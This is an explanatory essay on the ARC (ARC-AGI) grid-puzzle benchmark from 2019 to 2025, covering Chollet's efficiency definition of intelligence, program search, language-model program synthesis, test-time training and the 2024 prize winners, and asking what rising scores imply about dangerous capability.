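# ARC benchmark results from 2019 to 2025 and what they show about dangerous capability

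## The puzzles and the definition of intelligence behind them

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of small grid puzzles for testing artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Its organisers now call it ARC-AGI, after "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for a machine whose abilities are as general as a person's. (It is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, also called ARC, a nonprofit whose evaluation team became METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.) The 2019 set is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small interactive games. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers call this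 the first major change of format since 2019.

Machines did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports a top score on its hidden puzzles of 20% in 2020, 33% four years later, and 55.5% by the end of the 2024 competition. Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-2, where the winning score in the yearly competition was 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in December 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

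Some people read the rise as a warning. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), added a note to it shortly before publication because OpenAI had just announced how its new model, o3, scored on ARC and on tests of programming, mathematics and science. Until recently, Bengio had thought such an ARC result out of reach. He wrote that the trends behind o3 "could have profound implications for AI risks", and he listed loss of control among those risks. He also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 handled open-ended work in the real world, so his warning rested on the test scores.

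Chollet built ARC to measure learning. A solver looks at coloured grids and draws another grid, with no opportunity to behave well or badly. A high score is therefore evidence of danger only if it indicates some further ability or tendency. Judging whether it does requires knowing what a solver does and how its answers are scored.

### One puzzle

The organisers call each puzzle a task. Chollet and colleagues print task 0ca9ddb6 as their example, and geometor's *024 • History*, a log of a model working on the same task, lists one of its demonstrations cell by cell. The input is a grid of nine rows and nine columns, blank except for a red cell in the fourth row and third column and a blue cell in the seventh row and seventh column. The output keeps both cells and adds four yellow cells at the red cell's diagonal corners and four orange cells directly above, below, left and right of the blue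 cell.

Most people will immediately guess that red gets yellow corners and blue gets orange arms, but a single pair of grids also fits other rules. The yellow corners might go to whichever cell is higher, regardless of colour. A task therefore has several demonstrations, usually three. The solver must find a rule that fits all of them and apply it to a test input, a new grid whose output it has not seen.

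A grid can have any height and width from 1 to 30, and each cell has one of ten colours, which a machine receives as the digits 0 to 9. The solver must construct the whole output grid, including choosing its dimensions. An attempt fails if even one cell is wrong, and if a task has more than one test input, the solver must get every one right. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test input; the organisers now allow two. Random guessing won't work, because even a solver that knew the output was nine by nine would face 10^81 possible grids.

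The score is the percentage of tasks solved, with no partial credit.

People wrote most of the tasks by hand, each with its own logic. Chollet avoided generating them from a single program because a developer who worked out that program could solve everything it produced without general ability. Humans do well on the tasks without practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that an ARC-AGI-1 task takes them about 30 seconds on average. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one, but they may not be typical. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), Melanie Mitchell cites a 2021 New York University study in which online workers attempted forty of the easier tasks, and on average about 84% of them got each task right. The safest reading of "humans can solve ARC" is that nearly every task can be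 solved by at least one ordinary person, which is a weaker claim than that an ordinary person can solve nearly every task.

### What a solver may know beforehand

Every puzzle assumes some background knowledge. Even to see "a red cell with yellow corners", a solver must already be able to divide a grid into objects and background. Chollet therefore listed the knowledge that the tasks assume and kept it close to what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of assumptions that people are born with or acquire in their first few years.

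Core Knowledge covers objects, agents, number and elementary geometry. Objects hold together, persist when hidden, and affect each other by contact. Agents are objects that act to reach goals. Number includes counting, comparing and adding small quantities, almost all below about ten in ARC. Geometry includes lines, symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside. The tasks leave out whatever a person would have to learn from a culture, such as words, arrows and pictures of cats.

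The part about agents concerns how a solver interprets a picture, not whether the solver has goals of its own. The two are easy to confuse in a discussion of AI risk. In some tasks, a line turns at obstacles on its way to a target, and a person may understand the drawing most easily by imagining that the line is trying to get there. Chollet thought this assumption was useful for ARC but possibly unnecessary.

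Knowledge of the particular tasks is what a solver must not have. A developer who has seen a task can simply write the answer into the program. Chollet therefore wanted test tasks that were new to the system and also to the people who built it, a requirement he calls developer-aware generalisation. In 2019 he described one private set of 200 tasks alongside the 800 public ones. By 2024 Chollet and colleagues listed four subsets:

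| Subset of ARC-AGI-1 | Tasks | Who can see the tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Everyone | Show the format and the Core Knowledge involved |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Everyone | Let researchers check their own progress |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100, harder | The organisers, and companies whose models take the test | Score commercial models over the internet |
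| Private evaluation | 100, harder | The organisers only | Score competition entries on a sealed machine |

The organisers use the semi-private set to test commercial models. They have to send the puzzles to the company's servers, and after that they cannot be sure that the puzzles stay out of later training data. The private set carries much less of this risk because competition entries run without internet access, but that rule excludes the most powerful commercial models. Two ARC scores may therefore differ because they come from different subsets.

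### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet developed his definition in response to how AI researchers measured progress, which was to compare machines with people at particular tasks, such as chess or video games. This works fairly well for people, because a strong chess player must have learned the game, and the ability to learn chess is useful for learning other things. But a machine can reach the same strength because its developers programmed in the knowledge or gave it unlimited practice games. Chollet calls this "buying" skill, and an observer who sees only the skill learns little about how the machine would do at a game nobody had prepared it for.

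The definition separates the learner, which Chollet calls an intelligent system, from what it produces, which he calls a skill program. For the task above, the intelligent system might be software that studies the demonstrations and writes code, and the skill program would be the short routine it writes, which draws yellow corners around red cells. The definition attributes skill to the routine and intelligence to the process that wrote it.

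To put numbers on this, Chollet borrows from algorithmic information theory, where the complexity of an object, written H, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a when it has b to start from. If b already contains most of a, that program is short. Now take the shortest program that solves a given task well enough, and call it Sol. The main terms are then:

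- Priors: the share of Sol that the system already contains before it meets the task, or (H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)) / H(Sol). This lies between 0 and 1.
- Experience: the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. At each step Chollet takes the amount by which the new data could shorten the missing part of Sol, then adds up the steps and divides by H(Sol). Repeating what the system has already absorbed adds nothing.
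- Generalisation difficulty: the share of Sol that is still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples, or H(Sol | training solution, initial system) / H(Sol). This also lies between 0 and 1.
- Skill: the average score of the finished skill program over all possible test runs.
- Curriculum: the sequence of examples and feedback from which the system learns.
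- Scope: the range of tasks over which one wants to compare systems. Each task has a value, a weight for how much skill at it matters.

Generalisation difficulty is the least intuitive of these, and Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. Suppose a system learns that the point −0.75 has the label "false" and the point 0.15 the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on a new point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Generalisation difficulty measures the gap between the shortest rule that fits the past examples and the rule needed for new ones. If the shortest rule also works on the new ones, the difficulty is zero, and success on the task is no evidence of intelligence.

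The full definition combines the terms like this:

> intelligence = average over tasks in the scope of [ value × skill × sum over curricula of ( probability × difficulty / (priors + experience) ) ]

The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, each weighted by its probability, so a system that learns a task half the time gets half the credit. In simplified form, each task contributes expected skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by priors plus experience.

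In an example with invented numbers, two systems learn the same task to the same level. Skill and value both equal 1, and each system has one curriculum, which always succeeds and has an experience value of 0.1. The first system starts with priors of 0.1 and faces a difficulty of 0.6, so its result is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 3.0. The second starts with priors of 0.5 and faces a difficulty of 0.4, so its result is 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.67. By this measure, the first system is 4.5 times as intelligent as the second, although an examiner who saw only their answers could not tell them apart.

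Prior knowledge lowers the result here in two ways. It makes the denominator larger, which lowers the result by a factor of three, and it makes the task easier for that system, which lowers it by a further factor of one and a half. The two effects are linked because a system that already contains half of the solution can be missing at most about half, so the task's difficulty for that system cannot rise much above 0.5, whatever the training examples look like.

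Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, argues that nobody can calculate such a figure for a real system. H depends on the programming language, which theorists usually disregard because changing the language alters H by at most a fixed amount. But Chollet divides one H by another, and adding a fixed amount to both can change the ratio greatly. Gurevich imagines a task where the two lengths are 1 and 100, so the difficulty is 0.01, which is trivial. In a language where every length is a million units greater, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost exactly 1, the maximum.

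That language is contrived, and Gurevich grants that one could in principle pick a single sparse language and stay with it. But I would not dismiss the objection so quickly for ARC, where a solution may be a few lines of code and even a modest difference between languages is large by comparison.

Gurevich's other point is that no computer program can calculate H in general, or even approximate it to within a fixed error, and this problem can't be fixed. Chollet proves no theorems with the formalism, and Gurevich suggests treating it as motivation for the test. On that reading, the formula precisely defines what one would like to measure.

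An ARC score is much cruder, with no term for priors, experience or difficulty. Chollet tried to hold those quantities steady through the test's design, with a short list of assumed knowledge, a handful of demonstrations and hidden test tasks. To the extent that the design succeeds, a higher percentage reflects more efficient learning. But if a developer trains a model on huge numbers of similar puzzles, the model gains experience that the percentage doesn't account for. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now shows the financial cost per task as a stand-in for efficiency. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had no measure of how much generalisation the tasks required, and that he had not established the test's validity, meaning its power to predict performance at anything else. He expected that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of practical jobs from a few demonstrations,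 but called his claims "highly speculative".

### Who chooses the goal

In Chollet's formalism, the tester supplies the task, including the situations the system will face and the function that scores its responses. The tester also decides how much skill counts as a solution and how much each task is worth, choices that Chollet describes as subjective. He assumes that the system aims for high scores and explicitly leaves out why it would. In task 0ca9ddb6, the solver has to work out that yellow corners are the right answer, which someone else has already decided.

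Chollet's definition is narrower than some other ideas of general intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares it with Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which grade a system's performance and breadth, and with a proposal to compare machines with a well-educated adult on a battery of cognitive abilities. He treats these as different quantities, not rival estimates of the same one. A system can therefore do well by one definition and poorly by another without contradiction, and the same caution applies to the terms people use to describe risk.

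Dangerous capability means an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misuses or misdirects it, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long, many-step work without human help. Goal pursuit is steering toward an outcome as circumstances change, including outcomes that nobody asked for. A system can have one of these without the others. A model might write working attack code on request but fail at any job that takes more than an hour. Another might keep a company's books for a month and have no skill that could seriously hurt anyone. A chess program steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent tries, and can do nothing else. Philosophers go further with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Loss of control, the most alarming item on Bengio's list, would seem to need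 all three, since the system would have to be able to do serious damage, keep working unaided, and pursue an outcome its operators did not intend.

*ARC-AGI-3* calls goal-setting a "cornerstone of autonomy", and the benchmark's games withhold the objective, so a player has to work out what counts as winning. The designers still fixed the winning condition in advance. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, where most of the steep rise in scores took place, a solver only has to infer a rule from fixed pairs of grids and draw the next grid.

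## Searching for a program that solves the puzzle, 2020 to 2024

The first programs to solve a fair number of ARC-AGI-1 tasks tried a large number of possible rules on the demonstrations and kept those that fit. This method, called program search or induction, suits ARC because a solver can check a rule before using it. If the rule turns every demonstration input into the right output, it is worth trying on the test input. A solver that guesses the output grid directly can't check its guess this way.

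### From grid operations to an answer

The programmer begins by writing a small language of grid operations, such as "rotate the grid", "crop to the largest object" or "keep only the red cells". Each operation takes in one grid and gives back another, so the result of one can go straight into the next. The search then has four steps:

1. List every single operation, then every chain of two operations, then every chain of three, and so on.
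2. Run each chain on all the demonstration inputs.
3. Keep the chains whose results match the demonstration outputs in every cell.
4. Run a surviving chain on the test input and submit the grid that comes out.

A chain that fits all the examples can still be wrong, so most search programs choose the shortest such chain, on the theory that a short rule is less likely to fit by luck.

The number of possible programs multiplies with each added step. A language of 100 operations allows 100 one-step programs, 10,000 two-step programs and 10 billion five-step programs. This growth, called combinatorial explosion, puts a task whose rule takes eight steps out of reach even if every step is trivial.

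Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed under the name icecuber, won the first public ARC contest with a program that limited how many candidates it had to search. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes his method. Wind wrote 42 operations, or 142 counting variants (erasing a colour has one variant for each of the ten colours), and chained up to four of them, which allows about 407 million chains. But the program stored the resulting grids instead of the chains, and when two chains gave the same grids it kept only one copy. For example, rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original, so the search could drop every chain that started that way. This left at most about 10 million candidates for each task.

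Wind also restricted the language to operations on a single grid. An operation that combines two grids must be tried on every pair, and 10,000 stored grids make 100 million ordered pairs. But many tasks require combining grids. In task 0ca9ddb6, where red cells get yellow corners and blue cells get orange arms, one chain might draw the corners and another the arms, and neither would match the output alone. After the enumeration finished, Wind's program looked for stored grids that each matched part of the output and laid them over one another, treating blank cells as transparent. It then ranked the candidate solutions by simplicity and submitted the top three.

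### The 2020 contest

The contest ran for three months on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, and ended on 28 May 2020. Wind's program solved 20.6% of the private tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that no entry based on deep learning, which trains large neural networks, scored above 1%. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released that year, scored 0% on the public evaluation set when researchers gave it the tasks directly. Neural networks of the time learned from thousands of examples, far more than an ARC task offers.

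Much of the winning program's knowledge came from Wind, who developed the language after solving 200 ARC tasks by hand, according to *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Khalil and Sanner, 2022). *Formal Fields* (2020), which describes a rival program, reports that Wind also guessed what ideas the hidden tasks might contain and added operations for them. In Chollet's terms, this knowledge consists of priors supplied by the developer, and the program learned nothing from one task to the next.

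Wind's program also searched inefficiently. On tasks about moving or recolouring objects, Xu, Khalil and Sanner found that it went through over two million distinct grids, on average, before reaching a correct solution. Their own program, which described each grid as a set of objects and relations, needed about a thousandth as many. It solved fewer tasks overall, probably because its language was less expressive. They also found that Wind's program more often chose rules that fitted the demonstrations but failed on the test input.

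The organisers later reviewed all the 2020 entries and found that, for 49% of the private tasks, at least one team had found the solution. Every team had used some form of brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues conclude that a large fraction of ARC-AGI-1 "does not carry a useful signal towards AGI". They also write that a combination of the entries could have scored 49%, which is a little generous. That figure includes every task that any team solved, whereas a combined program would have had to choose a few answers to submit without knowing which team's was correct.

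Still, short combinations of operations that people wrote in advance can solve roughly half of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the programs that solved those tasks can only rearrange small coloured grids. A score of 20% or even 40% is therefore not evidence by itself that a system could harm anyone. But subtracting 49 points from every later score would not measure intelligence, because Bober-Irizar and Banerjee found that language models solved a different group of tasks from the search programs. A model that scores 50% may have solved many tasks that brute force could not.

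### Language models as programmers

For the next few years, program search improved mainly through better hand-written languages. Once language models could write code, researchers could replace the exhaustive list of chains with a model's guesses. They give the model the demonstrations, and it writes a program that might explain them, usually in Python, a general-purpose language. They still check each program against the demonstrations.

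Ryan Greenblatt, who usually writes about AI safety, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in June 2024, as described in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. GPT-4o was bad at reading grids, so Greenblatt supplied each one as an image and in several text forms, including lists of the cells in each connected shape. The prompt also contained worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o then wrote about 5,000 programs per task. For most tasks, Greenblatt picked the 12 programs that came closest to the demonstration outputs, showed GPT-4o their actual outputs, and asked for about 3,000 corrections in all. He chose the final answer by a vote among the programs that fitted every demonstration.

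On 100 tasks from the public evaluation set, the first 5,000 programs solved 37%. The corrections raised this to 50%, or 48% with two attempts per test input instead of three. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without corrections would have taken 100,000 programs per task, even with the best prompt.

Greenblatt first compared the public score with a record of 34% on the private set. Melanie Mitchell pointed out in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the private set was a different and harder test. Its rules banned internet access and set a 12-hour limit, which ruled the method out, so the organisers tested a version of it on their semi-private set, where it scored 43%. GPT-4o scored 5% on the same set when it answered directly, without search.

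Greenblatt and the organisers disagreed about what this meant. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, argue that a language model retrieves programs it has memorised and fails at even slightly unfamiliar problems. Greenblatt replied that several thousand random Python programs would be useless, so GPT-4o must be using the demonstrations to guess close to the right rule. He called this learning, though much weaker than a person's. GPT-4o may have seen the public tasks during training, but the organisers measured 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one, about what one would expect if memorised answers contributed little.

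Greenblatt took the result as some evidence that larger language models would keep gaining ability, and so as a reason for more caution. But he thought ARC was a poor measure of progress towards AI that could transform the world, because work on prompts and sampling might raise the score enormously without making models better at more realistic tasks. The second point looks stronger for this result, because the same model's score rose from 5% to 43% with the search that Greenblatt built around it.

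Jeremy Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes an evolutionary version of this search. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first writes up to 250 Python programs per task. The software ranks them by how many demonstrations they solve completely, then by how many cells they get right in the others. Sonnet is shown the best programs and their mistakes and writes revised versions, and the cycle repeats for up to four generations and 500 programs.

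Selecting only the highest-scoring programs can discard useful ideas. Suppose 30 programs solve the first two demonstrations and one solves only the third. A ranking by score would drop that one, although it may contain the part of the rule that the others lack. Berman therefore ran a second track that combined several parent programs in one prompt and included, for each demonstration, programs that did well on it.

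The method scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, while Sonnet answering directly scored 14%, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It is less clear how much of this came from evolution. In Berman's own test on 60 training tasks, four generations of 50 programs solved 45 tasks and a single generation of 200 solved 42, a difference that could easily be chance. Berman also used a model that did better without any search than Greenblatt's did.

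### What more computation buys

Brute-force search had also improved. Agnis Liukis, competing as alijs, reached 40% on the private set in 2024, the best result for any single Kaggle entry that searched a hand-written language. Kaggle entries could use the equivalent of about $10 of computation for 100 tasks. The leaderboard that Greenblatt and Berman entered allowed $10,000 for 500 tasks, or up to 200 times as much per task.

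Greenblatt scored three points higher than Liukis, but on a different set of hidden tasks. With 100 tasks in each set, a score near 40% has a standard error of about five points, and the organisers suspected that the sets were not equally hard. These scores therefore don't show that GPT-4o was a better puzzle solver than a well-made list of grid operations. Berman's 53.6% is a more convincing lead, but Berman, like Greenblatt, had the larger budget.

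Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's approach would reach 85%, the score required for the contest's $600,000 Grand Prize, if it tried about 100 million programs per task. This is a fair reading of the trend in Greenblatt's data, since it lies between two extrapolations from them. In the first, each doubling of the number of programs adds about three percentage points, as it did in Greenblatt's results. Knoop and Chollet give 2,048 programs per task for the 43% result, so reaching 85% would take 14 more doublings, or about 34 million programs per task. The second extends Greenblatt's own projection, which assumes that corrections always fix a fifth of the failures. He projected that 70% would take two million programs per task, and extending this to 85% gives roughly 160 million.

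Greenblatt expected the trend to break down within ten further doublings. Continuing it would also have been impractically expensive. It would have taken 100 million programs for each of 100 tasks, or 10 billion in total, which the organisers estimated would cost several million dollars.

Greenblatt's trend soon failed as a forecast of how many programs a high score would take. It implied that Berman's 53.6% would need around 24,000 programs per task, but Berman used at most 500. The following year, Berman reported 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. The evolutionary method was much the same, but the models now wrote candidate rules in plain English and had become so much better at reasoning that they did not need millions of extra guesses. In remarks that Willison quotes, Chollet described OpenAI's o3 as a similar search over chains of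 reasoning.

Chollet and colleagues drew a more lasting conclusion from the same trend: any search can score higher with more computation, so a score measures an approach at a particular computing budget. Greenblatt's best prompt solved 30% of the tasks with 1,024 programs per task and 34% with 2,048. But the approach includes a lot of human work, in this case on the prompts. Greenblatt's first prompt solved only 25% with 1,024 programs per task, and it would have needed about 43,000 to reach the 37% that all the prompts together achieved with 5,000.

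The software around a model still mattered in 2026. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.28% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks using a 350-line program that let it write and run code. The same program raised the scores of two other models by 10 and 20 points.

### Search without neural networks in 2026

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, which again searches without a language model or any other neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses the demonstrations, meaning a short program that leaves few errors to correct. Like Berman's method, it evolves candidate programs, but it uses hand-written pattern detectors based on Core Knowledge to propose the changes instead of a language model.

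AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, whose designers had removed puzzles that brute force could solve. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. According to ARC Prize, the top three entries in the 2025 Kaggle contest scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% at $0.20 per task. AlexNot's score was therefore close to that of the third-place entry, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The comparison somewhat favors AlexNot, because its developers could see the tasks it was scored on, while the contest used private ones.

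Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. That score and AlexNot's own are far below the 91.25% that won the 2026 contest. Still, AlexNot shows how much of even the harder test a search that uses little compute can solve when people supply the right building blocks.

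## Test-time training and the winners of ARC Prize 2024

In the two best entries in the 2024 contest, a language model predicted the output grid directly instead of writing a program to produce it, an approach called transduction. Before predicting, the model was briefly trained on the demonstrations of the hidden puzzles. This extra training, called test-time training, changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers normally leave the weights fixed once a model is in use.

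ARC Prize 2024 ran on Kaggle and scored entries on the 100 tasks of the private evaluation set. Each entry had 12 hours to run on one P100 graphics processor, or about seven minutes per task, with no internet connection. Teams needed a score of 85% to win the Grand Prize and had to publish their code to win any prize. The contest drew 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams, and none came near 85% (ARC Prize, 2024).

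MindsAI scored highest, with 55.5%, but was ineligible for a prize because it did not publish its code. The ARChitects won the first prize of $25,000 with 53.5%. Guillermo Barbadillo came second with 40%, the same score as Liukis's hand-written search. The half points come from tasks with two test inputs, which count here as half solved if one answer is right. The test had only 100 tasks, so the two-point gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects could easily be chance.

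### Why fixed weights were not enough

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. This worked badly on ARC, even for models that had been trained on similar puzzles. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) reports accuracy below 10% after fine-tuning, or further training, on ARC tasks. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports 18% on the private set for a model without test-time training, which is higher than the 11% that Chollet and colleagues give as the best score for transduction with fixed weights, but only about a third of what MindsAI scored.

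Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, describe MindsAI's approach, which they had been developing since 2023. They give the example of a puzzle whose answer is the colour of the only line that crosses no other. If choosing the thinnest line also fits the first few examples, a model that starts with that rule will process the remaining grids in terms of thickness and may never detect the crossings. Cole and Osman argue that the model needs to process all the grids again from a different starting point, and that changing its weights makes this possible. Training on the puzzle can also correct small errors, such as one wrong cell in an otherwise correct grid.

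On the private set, with a two-hour limit, Cole and Osman's main model solved 5 tasks when it answered directly, 13 when it voted across rotated and reflected copies of each puzzle, and 39 when it also trained on the demonstrations. A larger model, trained beforehand on only about a tenth as much data, solved more tasks than the main model with voting alone (18) but fewer when test-time training was added (26). Extensive prior training on ARC-like puzzles therefore seems to help mainly by making test-time training more effective. Cole and Osman call this prior training indispensable, and think it gives the model Core Knowledge and useful habits, such as checking a rule against every example.

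### Training on a single puzzle

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, published a version of the method that other researchers could examine in detail. It works like this:

1. Fine-tune a language model on about 600,000 artificial puzzles. Some come from programs that generate variations on the public training tasks, others from programs that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote.
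2. Take a test puzzle and hold out one of its demonstrations. The other demonstrations, together with the held-out input, form a small practice puzzle whose answer is known. Repeat this for each demonstration.
3. Multiply the practice puzzles by rotating, reflecting and recolouring them and by reordering their demonstrations.
4. Train an adapter, a small addition to the model's weights, on these practice puzzles.
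5. Rotate and reflect the real puzzle, predict an output for each version, undo the rotation or reflection, and take a vote.
6. Discard the adapter and go back to the model from step 1 for the next puzzle.

Task 0ca9ddb6, the one with yellow corners and orange arms, has three demonstrations. Any one of them can be held out, and the other two can come in either order, which gives six practice puzzles. A grid has eight orientations, counting mirror images, so the six become 48. If blank cells stay blank, the other nine colours can be shuffled in 9! = 362,880 ways, which brings the total to about 17 million. Many of these are duplicates, since the puzzle doesn't use all nine colours. Akyürek and colleagues use at most 250 practice puzzles per task and go through them twice.

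All 17 million derive from the same three pairs of grids, so they contain no further evidence about the rule, but they do train the model on what to ignore. In a recoloured copy, green cells may get grey corners, and a model that has only learned "red gets yellow corners" will fail. It has to learn to infer from the demonstrations which colour gets corners. But people chose these transformations because they knew that an ARC rule usually still holds after them, so the transformations, like Wind's grid operations, are prior knowledge from the developer.

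The adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Training leaves each of the model's original tables of weights, W, unchanged. The model then computes with W plus a constant times BA, the product of two thin tables, B and A. A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Akyürek and colleagues give B 128 columns and A 128 rows, so together the two hold about one million. Training adjusts only these numbers, to make the correct output cells more probable.

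The vote in step 5 has two rounds. Each orientation yields several predictions because the software also varies the order of the demonstrations. The three most frequent predictions from each orientation advance to the second round, where the two most frequent become the two permitted attempts.

To find out which parts mattered, Akyürek and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used a small model with one billion weights and 80 of the 400 public evaluation tasks:

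| Version of the method | Tasks solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Without rotations, reflections and recolourings | 13 |
| Training on single input-output pairs instead of practice puzzles | 18 |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 |
| Training only on the held-out output, not on the other demonstrations' outputs | 26 |

The claim that test-time training multiplies accuracy by up to six is based on the rise from 5 to 29 tasks. Akyürek and colleagues print some of these figures as percentages, but the losses they report make sense only as counts of tasks. A better model, with eight billion parameters, had a smaller relative gain. It went from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400 public tasks, a factor of 2.6, which includes the benefit of voting.

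Test-time training helped much less outside ARC. Akyürek and colleagues also tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language and reasoning tasks, with ten examples of each. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. It rose most on tasks with regular patterns, such as matching brackets, and fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, which requires step-by-step calculation. The models started from a higher score on BIG-Bench Hard than on ARC, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. But BIG-Bench Hard also had no equivalent of rotating a grid, and the table suggests that more than half of the tasks solved on ARC depended on such transformations.

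### How the ARChitects chose an answer

Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann describe the winning entry in *The LLM ARChitect*. They took an openly available language model with eight billion weights and cut its vocabulary from over 120,000 pieces of text to 64 symbols, so that each grid cell was exactly one symbol. They then trained it on several hundred thousand examples of ARC-like puzzles. The model could draw coloured grids and do very little else, so its score, like the search programs' scores, is not evidence that it could do harm.

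The ARChitects used two T4 processors instead of the P100, but time was still short. They split the hidden tasks in half and trained one adapter on each half. Training a separate adapter for each puzzle raised the score slightly in their tests but took too long.

The most original part of the entry is how it generated and compared candidate answers. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) explains the method with results from a later version. The model writes a grid one cell at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next cell, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole grid. Choosing the most likely cell each time can produce a wrong grid, because the model must fill in the top-left corner before it has worked out the rest. The ARChitects' software instead extends every partial grid until its probability drops below a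 threshold, 9% in the later version. The probabilities of all possible grids sum to one, so at most 11 grids can pass for any one version of a puzzle.

The software runs this search on 16 rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of the puzzle. On average it found about nine different candidates per task, and for 76% of the public evaluation tasks the right grid was among them. It then had to choose two. For this it transforms the puzzle in 16 new ways, transforms each candidate to match, and asks how probable the model finds that candidate in each version:

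> score of a candidate = P₁ × P₂ × … × P₁₆

In an example with two versions and invented numbers, candidate A has a probability of 0.60 in one version and 0.01 in the other, while candidate B has 0.30 in both. A has the slightly higher average (0.305 against 0.30), but the method picks B because its product is much higher (0.09 against 0.006).

Preferring stable candidates makes sense because rotating a puzzle does not change its rule, so the right answer should be plausible in every orientation. Many errors come from the order in which the model fills in cells, and rotation changes that order. Ranking candidates by the product of their probabilities scored 71.6% on the public tasks, compared with 66.6% for the average and 63.5% for the highest single probability.

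There is also a mathematical argument for multiplying. Franzen and colleagues measure the error of a set of probabilities by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, which is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart. To combine m versions, they take the m-th root of the product for each grid and divide by Z, the sum of these roots over all grids, so that the results add up to one. The error is then:

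> error of the combination = average error of the m versions + log Z

Z is 1 when all the versions agree, which makes log Z zero, and less than 1 when they disagree. Disagreement therefore makes log Z negative, so the combination has a smaller error than the average version. The theorem does not guarantee that the right grid ranks first for any particular puzzle.

Franzen and colleagues added the parts of the system one by one, again on the public tasks. The fine-tuned model alone scored 18.3%. Test-time training raised the score to 44.5%. Generating answers from 16 versions of each puzzle raised it to 62.5%, choosing by the product raised it to 67.6%, and the branching search raised it to 71.6%. About half of the gain came from test-time training, and the other half came from producing more candidates and choosing better among them. The whole procedure cost about two cents per task.

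They tried the same search and selection on sudoku, using a smaller model that had trained on ARC. It solved 53% of new puzzles, but only after further training on 128,000 sudokus. A person who had just learned the rules of ARC would need far fewer to learn sudoku.

### Writing a program or drawing the grid

Li and colleagues won the contest's top paper prize for comparing induction, where the model writes a Python program to solve the puzzle, with transduction, where it draws the output grid directly. They trained one copy of the language model Llama 3.1 8B for each method. Both copies learned from the same artificial puzzles, which another language model had made by recombining 100 programs that people wrote by hand. Even so, most of the test tasks that one copy solved were ones the other failed.

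Li and colleagues retrained both kinds of model several times from different random starting points. Models of the same kind tended to solve the same tasks and models of different kinds did not, so the difference between the two kinds wasn't just luck. The models that write programs did better at counting and at rules with several steps, while the models that draw grids did better at visual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. This is roughly what one would expect, since counting blue cells takes one line of Python, while a precise test for whether an irregular blob "looks tall" is awkward to write.

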